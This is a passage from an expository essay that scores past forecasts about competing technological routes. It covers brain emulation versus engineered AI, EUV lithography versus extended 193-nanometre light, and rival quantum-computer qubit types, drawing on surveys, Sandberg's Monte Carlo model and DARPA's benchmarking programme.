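Hanson later estimated how slowly engineered AI was progressing. In the talk *The Age of Em*, he described asking researchers with at least 20 years in AI how far the field had come towards human-level ability in that time. They typically answered 5 to 10% of the way, with no sign of acceleration. At that pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. But the researchers were judging the distance to a goal that nobody could measure, and the projection assumes a constant pace.

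Emulation seemed easier to schedule because some of its requirements follow measurable trends. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when $1 million would buy enough computing power to run a human brain at normal speed:

| What the model includes | Operations per second | Date if costs fall as for ordinary computers | Date if costs fall as for supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections between neurons and when each neuron fires | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
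| Also voltages and currents inside each neuron | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| Also the chemicals in each part of a neuron | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |

Most experts at the workshop behind the roadmap thought the right level of detail was in this range. A budget of $1 billion would bring the dates forward by 19 years on the ordinary trend and 11 on the supercomputer trend, moving the middle row to 2049 or 2022. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if the middle level is enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century, and emulation of simple mammals 10 to 20 years earlier. Such a schedule is uncertain even for the part with the best data, because the two trends differ by 35 years on the middle row and no one knows which row applies.

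### The case for engineered AI

Aeroplanes don't flap their wings, and the inventors who tried to copy birds most closely were not the first to fly. By the same reasoning, engineers might reach human-level AI without reproducing a brain. Someone copying the brain has to include whatever it happens to use, while an engineer can leave out anything that isn't needed. Schons draws the same comparison in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), noting that language models can finish a sentence as a person would although their structure is unlike the brain's.

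The analogy is weaker than it looks, because staying in the air is one ability and human-level AI requires thousands. The Wrights also had a formula for lift that they could correct by experiment, and AI researchers have no similar formula for intelligence. However, an engineered system may need far less computing power than an emulation. Moravec estimated that matching what the brain does, without copying how it does it, would take about 10¹⁴ operations a second, 100 million times less than the middle row of the table. At the roadmap's rates of progress, a tenfold gain every 3.7 to 6.4 years, engineers could afford that much computing power 30 to 51 years before they could afford enough for the emulation.

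Progress towards emulation might also help engineers build a mind of their own design first. An emulation can't run until all its prerequisites are met, but engineers can use any discovery about the brain as soon as neuroscientists make it. However, Sandberg and Bostrom thought scientists could learn how the brain's smallest parts behave without finding out how they produce intelligence. If so, engineers would gain little from the research until the emulation was running.

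### Sandberg's model of the last step

The roadmap's dates are for computing power alone. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, added the other prerequisites. An emulation needs a computer that some project can afford, a machine that can scan a whole human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. It arrives when the last of the three is ready. Each run of the model draws the dates at random:

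1. It picks a level of detail, usually close to the middle row of the table above, which sets the computing power needed.
2. It picks a budget between $1 million and $1 billion.
3. It fits a curve to a random sample of past computing costs and finds the year when the budget buys enough power. The curve is S-shaped, so progress eventually stops.
4. It picks a year within the next 30 for serious work on scanning to begin, then adds roughly ten years, give or take ten, for the scanner to succeed.
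5. From the same starting year, it draws a much more variable time for the neuroscience, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

Sandberg ran this 100,000 times with cost data from Koh and Magee, whose group at MIT also estimated improvement rates from patents. He then repeated it with an older data set from the economist William Nordhaus, and with an exponential curve that never flattens:

| | Koh and Magee's data | Nordhaus's data | Exponential curve |
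|---|---|---|---|
| Median arrival, if emulation arrives | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
| Middle half of arrivals | 2053–2080 | 2047–2074 | 2101–2129 |
| Chance before 2040 | 2.4% | 10% | Close to zero |
| Runs in which it never arrives | 20% | 51% | None |
| Hardware arrives last | 56% | 32% | Nearly always |
| Scanning arrives last | 8% | 17% | Rarely |
| Neuroscience arrives last | 35% | 51% | Rarely |

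The medians count only the runs in which emulation eventually arrives. With Koh and Magee's data, it arrives in 80% of runs, so the chance of emulation by the median year, 2064, is 40%. With Nordhaus's data, it arrives in 49% of runs, so the chance by the median year, 2059, is about 25%. Nordhaus's older data give an earlier median but a lower chance that emulation ever arrives.

Hanson, who had encouraged Sandberg to build the model, objected to the S-shaped curve in an early version that used Nordhaus's data. Under that curve, the cost of computing soon stops falling permanently. In about half of the runs, living tissue would always remain a cheaper way to run a mind than manufactured hardware. Hanson found this very implausible, since nothing suggests that evolution has made brains as cheap as physics allows. He also noted that a fixed range of budgets implies that the economy stops growing.

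The exponential curve has no floor, so emulation always arrives. It arrives about half a century later, though, because this curve follows the average pace of progress over the whole record and misses the speed-up after 2000. Hanson's objection therefore matters more for whether emulation ever arrives than for when.

The choice of data also changes how much warning a forecaster would get. If hardware is the bottleneck, emulations of small animals should appear years before a human one. If neuroscience is the bottleneck, Sandberg thought success could come suddenly, in a field that outsiders believed had stalled. He saw no good way to estimate how long the neuroscience would take, because nobody will know which past projects it resembles until it is well advanced. He described the model as mostly his own guesses and advised readers to take its predictions "with a great deal of salt".

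The model covers only emulation, so it can't show by itself which route will succeed first, but its results can be roughly compared with a survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. Their median respondent gave an even chance that human-level AI would exist by 2040, by any route. Sandberg's main version of the model gives emulation about a 2% chance by then. If both figures are right, emulation would account for at most about one in twenty of the cases in which human-level AI arrives by 2040.

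### Three surveys about the route

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey of 21 people at a March 2009 conference in Washington on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for human-level AI. Eleven worked or studied at universities, including six PhD students, and 17 of the 21 were doing AI research. The questionnaire offered seven specific approaches, including neural networks, probability theory, evolutionary learning and a large hand-written store of knowledge, plus a design that combined several. Whole brain emulation was not on the list.

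A strong majority of respondents favoured combined designs, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. That forecast is almost impossible to get wrong, because nearly any complicated program combines several methods. Probability theory was the most popular specific approach, but only a few people chose it. AI Impacts also warns that people who attend such conferences are probably more optimistic than other researchers about how soon human-level AI will arrive.

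The same respondents thought that an extra $100 billion a year would bring human-level AI forward by only a few years. Many of them expected the breakthroughs to come from a few dedicated researchers, and some thought that large amounts of funding would slow the field down. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, mostly on neural networks, and progress has been very fast. We can't know how fast it would have been without that money, but these respondents probably underestimated the effect of funding.

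Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) asked people at a conference in Oxford in January 2011 how similar the first human-level machine would be to a human brain, and had them choose the most likely of three answers. Of the 32 people who answered, 8 chose a very close copy (emulation), 12 chose a machine substantially inspired by biology, and 12 chose a completely artificial one, related to the brain as planes are to birds.

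An even split would be about 11 each, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 60% of the time, so the poll shows no favourite. The sample was also small and self-selected, and some people had come in groups that probably shared opinions. Still, a quarter of a well-informed audience in 2011 thought emulation was most likely to succeed first.

Müller and Bostrom ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to 549 people and received 170 replies, from four groups:

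- 43 of 88 participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI
- 72 of 111 participants in AGI conferences at Oxford
- 26 of about 250 members of the Greek association for AI
- 29 of the 100 most-cited living authors in AI

They asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to human-level AI, and let people tick as many of 17 boxes as they liked. These are some of the results:

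| Approach | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Programs that integrate several mental abilities | 42.0% |
| Algorithms learned from neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large data sets | 35.5% |
| A method nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Nothing will ever work | 17.8% |

The overall figure for emulation combines groups that answered very differently. In the AGI group 46% ticked it, while none of the most-cited authors did. The AGI group accounted for about two thirds of the ticks for emulation, and its conferences took place in Oxford, where Müller and Bostrom worked and where the 2008 roadmap came from. Only 29 of the most-cited authors replied, but if 10% of such authors favoured emulation, there would be about a 5% chance that none of the 29 ticked it.

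### Why the surveys are hard to score

The Brier score requires one winner and a probability for each route, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. Müller and Bostrom's percentages are the shares of respondents who ticked each approach, and they add up to about 474% because the average respondent ticked nearly five. Although 39.6% ticked neural networks, that doesn't mean anyone gave them a 39.6% chance. Several approaches can also contribute to the same machine, so there may be no single winner even after it exists.

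The Oxford poll comes closer, since each person could circle only one answer. But someone who thinks the chances are 40%, 35% and 25% circles the same answer as someone who is certain, so its counts aren't probabilities either. If they were treated as probabilities, the poll would score 0.59 if either of the two popular answers wins and 0.84 if emulation does, while giving all three answers equal probabilities would score 0.67. There is also no agreed way to decide between the two popular answers. Neural networks borrow connected neurons from biology, but Schons classes language models as engineered, like aeroplanes.

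The four plainer checks give only provisional results because the race isn't over. If the current leader wins, the top-ranked approach in Müller and Bostrom's survey, cognitive science, will have lost, since the leading systems of 2026 draw little on it. Those systems are neural networks that companies train on huge data sets with fast hardware, so the likely winner combines three approaches that the survey listed separately, the fourth, fifth and sixth items in the table.

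To some of the people building these systems, 2040 now looks late. The check on the established route counts against those who expected emulation first, because engineered AI was already in use and Hanson's projection of two to four centuries assumed that it would keep its old pace. Sandberg and Bostrom were more careful, and gave the risk that AI would overtake emulation as one reason for forecasting dates.

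### Bets on the current approach

As emulation has dropped out of most forecasts, people have argued more about which kind of engineered AI will reach human level. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for its 2025 panel on the future of AI research. About three quarters thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

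Nothing has settled the question since. Four months after the panel's report, language models reached gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad, but the AAAI had set no date or test for AGI. The phrase "scaling up current approaches" is also ambiguous. Developers have made their models larger but have also changed how they train them, for instance by rewarding long chains of reasoning that reach a correct answer. If AGI comes from a mix of larger models and new training methods, both sides could say they were right.

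AI researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush made a bet with a clearer test. Frankle bet that on 1 January 2027 a "Transformer-like model" would still hold the best results on most language benchmarks, and Rush bet against it. The *transformer*, a neural network design from 2017, uses a mechanism called attention to relate each word in a text directly to the others.

Forecasters disagree about the result, although the bet has less than a month to run. In April 2026, Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money market on the wager, gave transformers a 64% chance of still leading when the bet ends. On Metaculus, a forecasting site that opened nearly the same question in 2024, the forecast was 90% in February 2025 and 98% by November, from 19 people. If transformers still lead on 1 January, the 64% forecast will score 0.26 and the 98% forecast 0.0008. If they don't, the scores will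 be 0.82 and 1.92.

Part of the gap may come from the definition. Some newer models mix attention with other mechanisms, and people in the Manifold market asked whether those would count. One participant asked Rush about models that send each piece of text to a few of many smaller networks, and reported that these count if the smaller networks are transformers.

Leading on benchmarks at the start of 2027 is also a much easier goal than being first to human-level AI. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* stood at 44% in February 2026. That market counts a model as a transformer if it combines information from different parts of the text mainly through attention. Its traders seem to think the current design could keep its lead for now and still not reach human-level AI first.

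### Where the two routes are in late 2026

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. The field has still progressed from a very low start. Since 2008, researchers have mapped every neuron and connection in the brains of several adult fruit flies. They can also record the activity of about a million neurons at once in a mouse, compared with a few thousand in 2008. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain while telling each cell's individual signals apart. For the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, Schons puts the record at about half of them for a few minutes in a worm that could not move.

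Models of brains are similarly incomplete. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, ran a model with the wiring of all 140,000 neurons of a fruit fly's brain. When they fed it simulated sugar signals, it produced feeding activity that reasonably matched recordings from real flies. But most of the model was inactive during the test, and it could not fly, learn or court a mate.

In the same year, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took 14,000 graphics chips about ten hours. The researchers had no wiring diagram, so they estimated the connections from a scan of one author's brain, at a resolution a million times too coarse to show single cells.

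The roadmap listed computing power and money for scanning facilities as the most likely obstacles. Computers are still a limit for large brains, mostly because chips have to wait for data from each other, but Zanichelli and colleagues consider the lack of biological data more fundamental. Scientists seldom have data on both the wiring and the activity of the same animal's brain. They can't reliably work out from a neuron's structure how it behaves, and they don't yet know which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Hanson assumed that people could port the brain's program once they knew the language it was in, which they are still learning.

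The cost of mapping a brain fell from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm, in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on small animals, an improvement rate of about 0.13 a year. Rodent neurons are larger and more complicated, and checking the computer's tracing by hand costs about $1,000 per neuron. Mapping a human brain for about $1 billion would require a cost of one cent per neuron. At the past rate of improvement, getting from $1,000 to one cent would take about 86 years.

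AI could make that much faster. In 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, a program that traces neurons and cuts the checking by a factor of about 80, a reduction that would have taken 33 years at the old trend. The roadmap predicted that brain research would help AI, and in this case AI is helping brain research. Schons doubts that AI will speed up the rest of the work as much, because chemistry and physics limit how fast tissue can be prepared and imaged.

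Schons expects a good emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's, within three to eight years, and a first mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion. A first human emulation might follow by the late 2040s, close to the earlier part of Sandberg's main range, and cost tens of billions of dollars. Schons calls these estimates optimistic and says the first human emulation could be 20 to 50 years away.

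Engineered AI is much further along than brain copying. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and it got 49 right. Each would typically take a world expert about a day or less. According to *"It's Soon"* (The Free Press Journal, October 2026), DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI, which he defines as the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. Digg (November 2026) reports that his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of a "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%. Both help to run a company that is trying to build AGI, so they have inside knowledge but also an interest in predicting early dates.

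The forecast doesn't depend on believing them. Suppose that human-level engineered AI has the same chance of arriving every year, with an average wait of ten years from now. The chance that it takes more than 20 years is then only about 14%, and Schons's date for a human emulation is about 20 years away. Even in those cases, emulation would have to arrive on schedule to win. It could also win if governments stopped work on engineered AI but allowed work on emulation to continue, or if money on the scale of today's AI spending moved to brain research soon.

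If the goal is a working copy of a human brain, for testing treatments or studying how the brain works, engineered AI can't reach it by becoming more capable. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many people, so a copy of one particular person, with that person's memories, would come later.

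## Written forecasts checked: chip lithography and quantum computers

Nobody can finish scoring the surveys about human-level AI until someone builds it. Chip makers left a better record. Their engineers voted on rival routes at a series of meetings from 1997 onwards, and the route that eventually replaced the established one reached volume production around 2019.

### How light prints a chip

Factories print circuits onto silicon by *lithography*, a process much like photography. A machine shines ultraviolet light through a mask that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and lenses shrink the image onto a slice of silicon coated with a light-sensitive film called resist. After developing the resist, the factory etches the pattern into the material underneath, then repeats the cycle for dozens of layers.

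Light spreads as it passes the edges of a pattern, so lines much narrower than its wavelength blur together. Around 2000, a common rule of thumb was that the narrowest printable line was about half the light's wavelength. That meant about 97 nanometres (billionths of a metre) for light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and about 79 for 157, the shortest wavelength anyone expected lenses to handle. The industry planned to print 100-nanometre features in 2004 and 70-nanometre ones in 2007, so it seemed to need a new method within ten years. Nagel and Knight (about 2002), in *Is extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUVL) more promising than electron beam projection lithography (EPL)*, took opposite sides on which method it should be. But Knight reported that everyone agreed the existing method was "outmoded and must go".

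### Three votes

In November 1997 SEMATECH, a research consortium of chip makers, brought specialists from all the major companies to Colorado Springs to compare five candidates:

| Route | How it prints | Backers in 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) | Mirrors focus light of about 13 nanometres, which lenses would absorb | Intel and partners |
| SCALPEL, a form of electron projection | Electrons pass through a mask that scatters some of them away | Lucent Technologies |
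| X-ray | X-rays cast the shadow of a mask whose pattern is already the final size | IBM and Mitsubishi |
| Ion projection | Charged atoms do the work of electrons | Siemens |
| Direct electron writing | Many fine beams draw the pattern without a mask | None recorded |

X-ray printing was the most developed of the candidate methods, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Sematech litho meeting* (1998), but SCALPEL reportedly won a straw poll at the end of the meeting. Some participants had hoped to cut the list to two or three, but failed. Many could explain why a rival method had lost, but they also seemed to be backing away from the methods their own employers supported. The projected cost of printing one layer ranged from $50 with ions to more than $160 with direct electron writing, compared with less than $25 for the existing method. Several people recalled that the Concorde had not replaced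 the Boeing 747, and wondered whether any method would replace light for general use.

About 110 delegates voted again in December 1998, this time choosing EUV as the method "most likely to succeed", with SCALPEL second. SEMATECH's task force then recommended that the consortium focus its support on these two. Intel had been paying for EUV research since 1996, and by the time of the vote it led a group of companies that had pledged $250 million to three US national laboratories.

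The third vote, probably at the December 1999 workshop, was more precise. Participants named the best methods for each feature size, as Electronic Design's *Lithographers Look To EUV And EPL For Future Solutions* reports. The last column gives the method that chip makers first used in volume at each size. The industry later rounded most of these sizes down, so its "65-nanometre" chips, for example, correspond to the 70-nanometre row.

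| Feature size | Survey's favourites | What factories used |
|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 193 nm and 248 nm light | 248 nm light, about 2001 |
| 100 nm | 193 nm and 157 nm light | 193 nm light, about 2003 |
| 70 nm | 157 nm light, electron projection, EUV | 193 nm light, about 2005 |
| 50 nm | EUV, electron projection | 193 nm light, about 2007 |
| 35 nm | EUV, electron projection | 193 nm light, about 2009 |

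The favourites included the winner for the two largest sizes but not for the other three. Chip makers met or beat the industry's schedule without using any of the new methods.

### How 193-nanometre light lasted

The rule of thumb misled people because the wavelength is only one of three quantities that set the limit. The narrowest line in a dense pattern is

process factor × wavelength / aperture

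where the aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and the process factor covers the quality of the mask, the resist and the illumination. For a single exposure the factor cannot fall below 0.25. Around 2000 it was nearer 0.5 in production, so engineers still had room to improve it. Better lenses also raised the aperture:

| Light | Aperture | Narrowest line at a factor of 0.25 |
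|---|---|---|
| 193 nm | 0.93 | 52 nm |
| 157 nm | 0.93 | 42 nm |
| 193 nm through water | 1.35 | 36 nm |
| EUV, 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10 nm |

The technique in the third row ended work on the one in the second. Filling the gap between the lens and the silicon with water shortens the wavelength of 193-nanometre light to about 134 nanometres, well below 157. Microscope makers had used the same method since the nineteenth century. Burn Lin of the chip maker TSMC argued for it in 2002, when companies were struggling with 157-nanometre light, which air absorbs and which needed calcium fluoride lenses. Intel dropped the 157-nanometre route in 2003, and other companies followed.

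Repeated exposure then let factories use the old light to print patterns too fine for a single exposure. A factory can print every second line, shift the mask pattern and print the lines between, which halves the spacing. The 1997 cost figures had already suggested that this might save money. Printing a layer once with light cost less than $25, so printing it twice would cost about as much as printing once with the cheapest rival, and printing it six times would still cost less than direct electron writing. Each pass also needs its own etching, so the real saving was smaller. TSMC's first "7-nanometre" chips, in 2018, used only 193-nanometre light. By then some layers needed three or four passes, and a method that could print them in one had become attractive despite its price.

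### What held up EUV

EUV's supporters knew that the light source was their bottleneck. In 2001 the consortium's programme director estimated that it had to become ten times more powerful for the machine to print 80 silicon wafers an hour, the rate at which it would pay for itself. Each mirror reflected at best about 70% of the light. The prototype's camera had four mirrors and the mask was also reflective, so the light was reflected five times and only about 17% (0.7⁵) remained. The six-mirror camera needed for finer lines would leave about 8%, before counting losses at the mirrors that carry light to the mask.

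Solving this took most of two decades. Developers replaced the prototype's jet of xenon gas with droplets of molten tin, which a laser turns into a glowing plasma thousands of times a second. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to pay part of the research costs of ASML, the Dutch company that builds the machines. Samsung and TSMC were making chips with EUV in volume by 2019. Intel, which had started the effort in 1996, sold its first processors made with EUV in 2023.

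Electron projection had looked like the easier route. Lloyd Harriott of Bell Laboratories, which developed SCALPEL, promised that the changeover would involve "no huge disruption", because the method used the same resists as light. But electrons repel each other, so strengthening the beam to print faster also blurs the image. A brighter EUV source prints faster without this blurring. Neither electron projection nor the X-ray route, which was the most advanced of the five in 1997, has reached volume production.

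### Scoring the votes

The four checks for forecasts without probabilities (the top choice, the list, the date and the established route) give these results:

| | Straw poll, 1997 | Vote, 1998 | Survey by size, about 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the top choice win? | No | Yes, among the new methods | Only at 130 and 100 nm |
| Was the winner on the list? | Yes | Yes | Only at 130 and 100 nm |
| How wrong was the date? | About 15 years | About 14 years | About 12 years |
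| Did they foresee the established route's progress? | Partly, since some expected 193 nm light to reach 100 nm | No | No |

None of the votes set its own date, so the timing errors here are measured from the plans of the time. The industry expected a new method at 100 nanometres in 2004 and at 70 nanometres in 2007, and in 2001 EUV's supporters still said it could work at 70 nanometres by 2005. Arthur Zafiropoulo, who ran a company that made lithography machines, called EUV "the only technology that will be successful" but doubted that test machines would arrive before 2007. Nagel gives the slow end of the official roadmap as lines of about 50 nanometres by 2011, which was still eight years too early for EUV.

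Whether the 1998 delegates were right depends on what they thought they were predicting. If it was which method would replace light once light could no longer print smaller features, they chose correctly from five candidates, two decades in advance. If it was which method would print 70-nanometre features, their choice lost to one that was already on sale. A forecast that gave each of the later survey's three favourites for 70 nanometres a one-third chance, and other methods none, would have a Brier score of 1.33. Giving the three favourites and "none of these" a one-quarter chance each would have scored 0.75.

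Funding also helped the 1998 forecast come true. The delegates' employers paid for the research, and SEMATECH moved its money towards the methods that did well in the votes. That can explain why X-ray and ion printing faded after 1998. It is a weaker explanation for why electron projection lost, because SEMATECH supported it alongside EUV until at least 2001, and Nikon and IBM were developing their own version. Peter Silverman of Intel argued that the industry could not afford to develop both, but by the last workshop, in August 2001, others had concluded that choosing only one was too risky.

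### Six kinds of qubit

Quantum computers offer a race with equally good records and no winner yet. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, while a *qubit* can be in a combination of the two. Machines that control many linked qubits should solve a few kinds of problem far faster than ordinary computers can, including the factoring of large numbers, on which much of today's encryption depends. Slight disturbances destroy these combinations, so builders spread the information in one reliable *logical qubit* over many unreliable physical ones. This works only if the physical qubits are accurate enough for each enlargement to remove more errors than it adds. The main kinds of physical qubit are:

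- *Superconducting circuits*, which IBM and Google use, are tiny circuits on a chip near absolute zero that respond to microwave pulses.
- *Trapped ions* are charged atoms that electromagnetic fields hold in place while lasers or microwaves change their states.
- *Neutral atoms*, also called cold atoms, are uncharged atoms that focused laser beams hold in large arrays.
- *Photons*, particles of light, can carry a qubit in a property such as polarisation.
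- *Spin qubits* use the magnetic direction of an electron or nucleus inside a semiconductor.
- *Topological qubits* would protect information by spreading it across an unusual state of matter, and KPMG's *Q-Day* (2026) notes that some experts doubt Microsoft's announcement of a chip with such qubits in February 2025.

### The panel that would not choose

In 2002 the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), which funded research for US intelligence agencies, asked a panel of 18 scientists for a plan. The updated version is *A Quantum Information Science and Technology Roadmap* (2004). The panel agreed unanimously that it was too soon to pick a smaller number of "winners", and added that the eventual technology might not exist yet. It reasoned that choosing early could pull money away from approaches that would turn out better, and that working on several at once reduced the risk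 that all would miss the goals.

The panel wanted researchers to know by 2007 how accurately they could operate qubits and correct errors, well enough to judge whether a large machine was possible. By 2012, it wanted them to have a quantum system too complex for ordinary computers to simulate. The panel called these goals desired outcomes, not predictions, though it considered them attainable.

Google announced in October 2019 that it had reached the second goal with a chip of 53 superconducting qubits. It estimated that the best supercomputer would need 10,000 years for a calculation the chip did in 200 seconds. IBM replied that 2½ days would be enough, and in 2022 a Chinese team described a method that took about 15 hours on 512 graphics chips. So the goal slipped by at least seven years, and Google, like the lithographers, had underestimated the established route. Nicolas Menicucci, a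 physicist who answered a later survey, proposed that forecasters treat simulation on ordinary computers as one more competitor, since its progress moves the target.

The panel's caution seems to have held up better than its dates. Google's chip used a type of superconducting qubit called the transmon, which a group at Yale introduced in 2007. A forecaster who chose the approach with the most qubits in 2004 would have picked nuclear magnetic resonance, which manipulates molecules in a liquid. In a talk that April, *Prospects for Quantum Computation*, DiVincenzo (2004), an IBM physicist and member of the panel, listed a seven-qubit machine of that kind, while other approaches had managed one or two qubits and the neutral-atom computer was only a proposal. But the signal from such liquids shrinks as the molecules hold more qubits, and the approach soon stopped being a serious candidate. DiVincenzo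 hoped for ten or more qubits within ten years, and a group in Innsbruck linked 14 trapped ions in 2011. His last question in the talk was whether the field was willing to pick a winner.

### How neutral atoms rose in the ratings

Since 2019 Michele Mosca and Marco Piani have surveyed leading researchers every year for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research organisation. Their company, evolutionQ, sells protection against quantum code-breaking, so it has an interest in forecasts that quantum computers will arrive early, but no obvious interest in which type of qubit they use. The experts rate the potential of each type, which makes these surveys the closest thing the field has to a regularly updated forecast of which route will succeed.

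In the expert survey for *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2022* (Mosca and Piani, 2022), superconducting circuits ranked first and trapped ions second, as in the three previous surveys, and neutral atoms were gaining after recent experiments. One respondent thought a clear winner was more than ten years away. The order was the same in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023* (Mosca and Piani, 2023), where more experts also saw promise in photons. In *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (Global Risk Institute, 2024), neutral atoms overtook trapped ions and came almost level with superconducting circuits.

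| Edition | Experts | Neutral atoms | Chance of a code-breaking machine within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 40 | Third, rising | 10–27% |
| 2023 | 37 | Behind the two leaders, rising | 17–31% |
| 2024 | 32 | Second, close behind superconducting circuits | 19–34% |
| 2025 | 26 | Praised for "truly spectacular" progress | 28–49% |

The last column is the experts' average answer to a separate question about a machine that can factor a 2,048-bit number within 24 hours. Each expert picks a range, such as 30 to 70%, and the two figures are the averages of the low ends and the high ends of those ranges.

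Neutral atoms rose in 2024 after a Harvard-led team published calculations with up to 48 logical qubits on neutral-atom machines in December 2023, although in the largest of these the team could mostly detect errors but not correct them. The question also changed from earlier editions, which asked about building a machine with about 100 logical qubits within 15 years, while the 2024 edition asked about doing so within ten. A shorter deadline should help the routes that already lead, so the new wording probably doesn't explain why neutral atoms rose. Trapped ions may have fallen partly because some of their best 2024 results came out after most experts had replied.

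Daniel Gottesman of the University of Maryland still favoured superconducting circuits, because they were close to having enough physical qubits and mainly needed to become more accurate. Trapped ions were nearly accurate enough, but machines had far too few of them. Neutral atoms had attracted attention, but some "critical elements" still needed to improve. Other experts expected machines to combine several kinds of qubit instead of one kind winning, much as the sequencing of the complete human genome combined two kinds of long read.

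Experts can favour several routes at once, as they could in Müller and Bostrom's survey, so we can't calculate a Brier score from their ratings. The goal is also imprecise. One respondent to the 2024 survey pointed out that the answer depends on how long a calculation the machine has to run, and thought 100 logical qubits could arrive within two or three years if about 100 steps were enough. Simpler checks are still possible. If neutral atoms win, the ratings from 2019 to 2023 will have put the wrong route first, but every edition will have listed the winner.

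The forecast dates have been less steady. The average estimated chance of a code-breaking machine within ten years has risen in each edition of the survey since 2022. But the experts surveyed from 2019 to 2021 gave higher chances for the mid-2030s than those surveyed in 2025, according to the consultant Marin Ivezic's (2026) review of the latest edition. One regular respondent admitted in 2023 to deliberately giving roughly the same probabilities every year since 2019, which pushes the expected date back a year each time.

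With so few experts, small changes in who replies can also move the results. Mosca and Piani surveyed only 26 experts for *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, published in March 2026. Half of them put the ten-year chance at about 50% or more, up from ten of 37 two years earlier. Ivezic points out that none of the 26 works in China, which the same experts consider the most likely challenger to North America.

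### Results that arrived after the survey

The 2025 edition was out of date by the time people could read it. Quantum computers have too few physical qubits to break codes, but theorists have been reducing the number needed. The estimate for factoring a 2,048-bit number fell from about 100 million physical qubits in 2012 to 20 million in 2019 and under one million in May 2025. Early in 2026, after the survey closed, researchers published a design called Pinnacle that would need fewer than 100,000, on optimistic assumptions. The estimate thus fell a thousandfold in 14 years, an improvement rate of about 0.5 a year.

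Qubit counts have grown more slowly. Google went from 53 qubits in 2019 to 105 on its Willow chip in 2024, a rate of 0.14 a year, because it spent those years making qubits more accurate. On Willow, each step up in the size of the error-correcting code cut the error rate by a factor of 2.14, which answered the question that the 2004 panel had wanted answered by 2007. With the same reduction at each further step, a logical qubit that fails once in a million rounds of correction would take 1,457 physical qubits, so 100 of them would take about 146,000. The codes in the Pinnacle design pack more logical qubits into the same hardware, but they require links between distant qubits, which are hard to make on a chip.

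Neutral atoms suit such codes better because lasers can move the atoms next to each other. In September 2025 a team at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) reported an array of 6,100 atoms, but it did not run calculations on all of them. In 2026 a neutral-atom group showed errors falling as its code grew, as Google had. Also in 2026, researchers from Caltech and the company Oratomic published a design for factoring with neutral atoms. That work is a calculation of what a future machine would need, although Ivezic describes it as a demonstration.

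The weakness of neutral atoms is that they are slow, as the experts of 2025 also noted. A round of error correction takes about a microsecond on a superconducting chip and roughly a thousand times as long with neutral atoms. If both machines needed the same number of rounds, a calculation that took the chip five days would take the atoms nearly 14 years. Designers can recover some of that time by running more operations in parallel, which uses more atoms. A forecaster could therefore reasonably expect neutral atoms to be first to reach 100 logical qubits and superconducting circuits to be first to factor a 2,048-bit number in a day.

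Trapped ions are still a contender. Helios, a machine from the American company Quantinuum dating from November 2025, has only 98 ions but very accurate operations. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Cryptographically Relevant Quantum Computer (CRQC)* ranks it as the most accurate of the leading machines and judges that neither Helios nor Google's machine is close to breaking codes. Quanta Magazine's *Building a Quantum Computer, One Fragile Qubit at a Time* (August 2026) concluded, much as the 2004 panel did, that no one yet knows which technology will win.

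### DARPA's test

The US defence research agency, DARPA, is now checking the rival designs one by one. Its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, which began in 2024, aims to determine whether any of them can reach "utility-scale" operation by 2033, meaning that the machine's results are worth more than it costs to run. A company first explains its concept, then spends about a year defending a detailed development plan. Finally, government-appointed experts test whether the hardware works as promised.

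In November 2025 DARPA moved eleven companies into the second stage, including builders of superconducting, trapped-ion, neutral-atom, photon and silicon-spin machines. Microsoft, with topological qubits, and PsiQuantum, with photons, had already reached the last phase of an earlier DARPA programme with the same purpose. The agency judges each design against the goal, not against the other designs, so it could approve several or none.
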